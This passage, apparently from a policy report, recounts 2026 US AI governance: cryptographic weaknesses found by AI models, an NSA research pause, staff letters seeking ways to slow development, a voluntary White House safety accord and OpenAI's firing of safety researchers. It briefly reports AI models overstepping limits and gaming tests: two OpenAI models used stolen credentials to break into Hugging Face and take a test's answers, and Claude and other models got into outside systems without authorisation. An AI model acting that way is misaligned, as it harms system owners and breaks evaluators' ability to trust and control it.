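The process was also less voluntary than the order implied. The clause on licensing does not stop officials from using powers they already have. In June the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini writes that this "effectively" took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.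 If the report is right, officials got more control over some models than the public text gave them, but outsiders cannot tell what standard they applied.

### The cryptography disclosures

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time without a secret key. A new mathematical shortcut can weaken encryption even if the software has no bugs. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* publicly described two such shortcuts, neither of which affected systems in use.

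Anthropic and OpenAI reported other findings privately to the government because these did affect cryptography in use. Each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Reporting privately follows a common practice among security researchers of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling anyone who might exploit it. VandeHei reports that the talks had been going on since the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent.

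On 2 December the NSA and two other federal agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Neither the agencies nor the companies named an affected algorithm. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to reassure people that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

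The agencies wanted organisations to switch sooner to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the switch, so the disclosures affected the policy's timing but did not start it. The agencies cited the discoveries in their own announcement, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. This is better evidence than a warner's memoir because it comes partly from the officials who were warned, although they also wanted to advertise their partnership with the industry.

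### The request to pause research

The NSA also asked the companies to stop looking for further weaknesses. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the agency's request. They said Anthropic had paused it since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

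In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They supported the government's call to switch to post-quantum cryptography and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They did not mention a pause. On slowing research, they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award.

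Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and welcomes closer cooperation between companies and security agencies. But she argues against slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less testing would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

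Some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). If the same gap applies to cryptography, a pause that began in October would stop protecting anyone in about January, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption. Most organisations will presumably take longer. On these figures, Goldwasser is right that a pause cannot hold back discovery for long enough.

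Her argument is weaker against another of the NSA's worries. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the American work. A pause limits how much there is to steal, even if Chinese researchers would eventually find the same weaknesses. Tighter security around the results might also limit theft, with fewer drawbacks than a pause, but only if the companies can keep determined spies out.

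The Reuters story also describes rules the NSA was considering in early December. Researchers in the industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Wheatley notes that a clearance rule could shut foreign employees out of research they had begun. It would also let the government stop individual scientists from working in the field. When Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, he lost his role as a government adviser but could still do physics.

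Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work was done, because encryption was a special case. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's researchers were privately very frustrated by the pause. The companies had reported a danger and supported a faster repair, but the government also restricted the people who had reported it.

### What officials could check, and what the public could not

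Trump signed his order eight weeks after the bank meeting, while the open letter on screening DNA orders had not led to a law six months after it was published. This does not prove that showing officials a capability works better than writing to them, because a president can sign an order without Congress and the letter asked for a law. The danger was also more obvious by 2026, so a letter then might have had more effect than the letters of 2023. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published a letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But it mainly urged organisations to protect themselves and came after Trump had signed his order, so it is little help as a comparison.

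A better reason to think the evidence mattered is that officials could check it, as they could the Frisch–Peierls calculation in 1940. They could not check a one-sentence statement about extinction. Some AI findings are easier to verify than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can test a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. If a result only makes an attack faster, specialists may have to check the mathematics, and even a computer-checked proof needs someone to confirm that it proves the intended claim. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the people and skills to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis.

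That expertise gave the NSA great influence over the response. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Wheatley, said that the agency both protects communications and spies on them, so outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that breaks codes may want to see a new weakness first for its own reasons. Publishing the details would have let independent cryptographers check the NSA's judgement, but it would also have helped attackers. Publishing them after most systems had switched would avoid much of that problem, but neither the companies nor the government has promised to do so.

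Framing the danger as a security threat also kept the response narrow. When Trump signed the June order, the White House insisted it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The order does not deal with job losses or with models that deceive their users, and its tests might not detect a model likely to escape its developer's control. Companies can demonstrate only abilities their models already have, so demonstrations are of little use for dangers that governments need to prevent before they exist, such as mirror bacteria.

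The companies had their own interests in how officials and the public saw these abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies in September as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A model that alarms the Treasury may also impress a bank looking for security software. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to a photograph caption in Ben-Sasson (2026), *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* The government announced the cryptographic discoveries less than two weeks later. There is no public evidence that the share sale affected the timing, and the companies say they consulted officials on what to disclose and when. But they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check the timing.

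Self-interest does not explain everything the companies did. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, and reporting the cryptographic weaknesses led to a pause that its researchers disliked. The larger problem is that a company controls access to its unreleased models, so it can choose what officials see. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger can write to the government, as AI company staff did in July 2026, but usually cannot show officials the model without the company's permission.

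## What did the US government do when AI company staff asked for the means to slow development?

Employees of rival AI companies signed two joint letters in 2026. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon permission for two uses of AI. In July, more than a thousand people from the leading companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development, in case the world ever needed them. Nine weeks later, President Trump and six companies agreed on safety checks that included no way to slow development.

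### The February letter on military uses

The February letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restrictions, but Anthropic would not let it use them to spy on Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. The signers believed the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused, by making each company afraid that the other would give in. They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together".

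Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* gave an early count of more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, so about one in 1,200 had signed. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 staff, so at least one in 250 had signed there. Google's staff were asking for a limit that the company had dropped a year earlier, when it ended its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.

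OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said the terms kept limits on both uses. The Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work. The office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, called the decision unprecedented.

The signers had wanted each company to risk losing government business in the hope that its competitor would do the same, but nobody could force either company to do so. The July letter took a similar problem to the government.

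### What the July letter asked for

The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, concerned AI systems that do AI research. If a model can help design a successor that is better at the same work, progress could speed up with each generation, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

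The signers argued that governments and companies might need extra time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow all of them together. They therefore asked the US government to back work with other countries on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

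The signers asked for the option to slow development, not for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had spoken to many of them. He said "they don't want a pause" but were worried about where the technology was going.

There is a practical reason to ask for the means to slow down before asking for a slowdown. Suppose two companies would each like three more months to test a model that can do AI research. If only one waits, it falls three months behind, and its rival releases a similar model anyway. Both may therefore go ahead, even though both would rather wait. A promise to wait helps only if each company can check that the other is keeping it. Negotiators had this problem with underground nuclear tests in the 1960s, even though they could measure seismic waves.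 Automated research takes place inside data centres, where outsiders see very little of it. Some experts told Nolan that the solution would have to resemble nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and a way to verify them.

The wording also made *Pacing the Frontier* easier to sign, because someone who thought the current pace was safe could still agree that the world should be able to change it. But the letter gave officials little to act on. It did not name an agency, a budget, a deadline or a first step, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked for a committee with three specific tasks.

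### Who signed it

The letter had 1,134 signers on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the website from 29 July lists 1,171, and by 9 September there were more than 1,300. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

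Most earlier letters from AI staff had put the signers at odds with their employers. The four OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter while still at the company all did so anonymously. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who signed were publicly agreeing with their companies. This made the list of signers much longer and gave it more authority, but it also makes the number of signatures weaker evidence of how many people would have spoken up against their employer's wishes.

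The signers also wanted different things. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies had to coordinate to slow the race, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered US support vital for people in other countries too.

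The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the industry shortly before the letter appeared. Two OpenAI models had used stolen credentials to take the answers to a test they were being given, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. The break-in was a focusing event, but the letter concerned a somewhat different danger, that of AI systems designing their successors. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that the two problems "kind of go hand in hand", because handing AI research to systems that might not do what their developers intend would be reckless.

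### Six weeks without an answer

The letter led to no obvious change in Washington that summer. The government was already checking some new models under the voluntary arrangements in Trump's June order, and it had restricted several of them. Senator Warner had already proposed compulsory government testing of the most advanced models on 21 July, a week before the letter (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*).

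On 4 August, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain about unpredictable decisions and unclear standards in its oversight of AI, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Their complaint concerned how officials had treated particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not whether to slow the whole industry.

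The companies did more than the government during these weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. A company can evidently pause for a while on its own, but on 28 August OpenAI still began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### The resignation and the chief executives' calls

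On 7 September, Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned publicly. He had worked on training methods for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior staff were the most worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies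 are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that such estimates were not new. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, or 10% when asked about losing control of AI.

Coxon was free to criticise both companies because he had left, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm from the inside what he wrote. Together they gave the public better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed than a resignation or an official statement alone could have. But none of them had proposed a measure that a government could adopt.

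On 11 September, Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside his company and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so an agreement to slow down might break it. A waiver would let the companies discuss safety without that risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed.

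Trump had dismissed fears of extinction the day before. On 13 September, reporters in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. He conceded that guardrails were possible, but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". He treated AI as a race with China, in which asking for the means to slow down sounds like asking to lose. The signers of the July letter had tried to avoid this by asking for an international effort, but Trump did not take up that part of the request.

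### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the main AI companies. That morning he had promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. He and six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four steps that companies should take when they train and release frontier models:

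- set up internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems;
- have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of the board receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

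Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies were not among the six. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake. He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. However, investigators mostly act after someone has broken a law, and the July signers wanted time to prevent harm. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also said that rapid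 progress had made the House's earlier proposals for AI legislation obsolete.

The signers disagreed with the White House about what the accord had achieved. According to the accord, turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as Sacks declaring the work finished.

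Outside observers were also divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord a positive step in many ways, though it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports him saying that the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

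### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked

On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

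Because one objection was enough and nobody voted, this does not show that most senators opposed compulsory reviews. It also does not show that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed every safety law, since he had been negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar's talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up the bill before the election.

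Meanwhile, two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Members of both parties had therefore made several proposals, but the sponsors had not united behind one. Cruz's objection left the voluntary accord as the only new federal measure that day.

### How the result compares with the request

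| What the July letter asked for | What the accord and its follow-up provided |
|---|---|
| Support from the US government | The president's backing, and a task force that agreed deadlines with the companies |
| An international effort | Commitments from six American companies, with no foreign government or company taking part |
| Technical tools for pacing development | Plans for technical safety controls, which each company applies to its own models |
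| Governance tools for pacing development | Internal teams, outside auditors, board committees and regular meetings between companies |
| A way to slow the whole frontier together | None |
| Attention to automated AI research | None of the four steps deals with it specifically |

The accord meets parts of the request only under a broad reading of "governance tools". An auditor might find that a company's controls are failing, and the board might then delay a model. But its rivals could continue developing theirs, which is the situation the signers had hoped to avoid.

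The regular meetings are the part of the accord closest to coordination. Companies could use them to discuss how a joint slowdown would work, but the four steps do not include the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for. Without one, lawyers might advise executives not to discuss holding back their models.

The accord also goes further than the July letter by including audits, which the letter's signers had not requested. California's SB 53 does not require audits, but it may offer an indirect way to enforce the new promises. If a company included its audit commitment in the safety plan it publishes under that law, the state could fine it for breaking the commitment, even though the White House could not.

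### What brought the accord about?

The text of the accord suggests that it was prompted more by AI incidents than by the July letter. Under its first step, companies are asked to ensure that models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to these failures. The four steps do not mention automated research or the pace of development, which the accord would probably have covered if the letter had been its main source.

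The chief executives had more direct influence than their staff because they were in the room. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the principles. Amodei had promised outside evaluation 18 days earlier and Altman had matched him, so two of the six signers had already accepted the third step in some form. Others wanted less. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. All six could sign a set of internal controls, but probably not a joint slowdown.

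Public opinion mattered too, but at the lunch it led mainly to promises of local benefits rather than slower AI development. Many communities in both Republican and Democratic areas opposed new data centres, and Trump said the executives had agreed to win them over by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. The coming midterm elections also gave senators a reason to look active on AI. Warner, for example, was running for re-election and had made AI a central issue in his campaign.

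The staff letter may have helped indirectly. Schulman signed it partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone in the industry would know that everyone else saw a possible need to coordinate. Executives take less of a risk by calling for a slowdown if they know that a thousand employees, including the chief scientists of rival companies, have endorsed the means to slow down. Amodei and Pachocki had both signed the letter, and Pachocki wrote on 6 September that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. But Anthropic had argued in June, before the letter, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI research. Amodei, its chief executive, might well have given his September speech without the letter, particularly after the hacking incidents.

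Trump and the companies would probably have signed a similar accord at about the same time even without the July letter, but they would have been less likely to do so without the incidents. Trump had opposed new AI rules for most of the year, and the hacks gave him and the companies something specific to promise to prevent.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 9 October, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

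The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared that the way OpenAI had explained the dismissals to its staff had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

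Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control how staff share details of unreleased models, and OpenAI said the three had used disappearing messages, which make it impossible to check later what they shared. But the missing messages also prevent outsiders from testing OpenAI's claim, and a rule against careless communication can easily discourage useful warnings. No public evidence shows that the company fired the three for supporting a slowdown, which its chief executive had endorsed a month earlier.

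In mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company as assessors. The assessors publish their findings independently, but they and OpenAI jointly set the scope of their access, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic had given six METR staff similar access in October and had no right to veto their reports. These arrangements carry out part of what Amodei and Altman promised in September, and they give outsiders much better information than an occasional private message would.

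They are less useful to an employee who is worried about something outside the agreed scope, or who thinks managers are keeping it from the assessors. That person would have to go around the official channel and might lose their job. The whistleblower bill pending in Congress would not clearly protect private messages to an outside evaluator. Going around the channel was also much riskier than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI had endorsed. If staff conclude from the dismissals that only approved warnings are safe, governments will hear mostly about dangers that companies are willing to discuss.

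### Were the companies serving themselves?

Much of the suspicion fell on Anthropic. Coxon complained that a company convinced of its own virtue will always find a reason to keep racing. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement with a similar charge, that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

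The money involved gave critics another reason for doubt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a value that could exceed $2 trillion, and it reportedly warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". US law requires companies to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, so the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic was either sincere or boasting about a powerful product. The antitrust waiver gives stronger grounds for doubt. Companies that are ahead have the most to gain from a joint slowdown, because it could preserve their lead.

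Defenders can point to what the companies risk. A real slowdown would delay the products Anthropic and OpenAI need to justify their valuations, and Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Anthropic also kept its promise to let in outside evaluators, who may publish things that embarrass it. Most of the July signers were employees rather than executives, although many presumably hold shares in their companies.

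Self-interest could also explain why some executives resisted a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so Huang had a commercial reason to play down the danger, just as Anthropic may have had one to emphasise it. The July letter is weak evidence of good faith, because the companies gave up nothing by asking for a future option. Amodei's offer of access in September is stronger evidence, because it meant giving up some of his company's control.

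### What had changed by December?

The accord had no dates for two months, until the White House published deadlines on 3 December that it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and should aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by the same date.

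The companies agreed on these dates with a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. None of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish, and the commitments remain voluntary.

The international part of the July request had made the least progress. No foreign government had joined the accord, and Trump still described AI mainly as a contest with China. Even a US–China channel for reporting AI incidents would give the signers only a small part of what they wanted. Each government could use it to warn the other that a model had escaped, but not to verify that the other had slowed its research. In October, campaigners outside the companies took up a stronger version of the request. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,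 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Congress may offer a better chance of binding rules. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas that would let legislators question company staff under oath. Members could return to the Senate negotiators' September draft, which according to Stan would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies.

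A law on testing or liability would still not be the tool for slowing development that the July signers asked for, though compulsory tests could be part of one. Trump could also veto the law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, so supporters would need many Republican votes.
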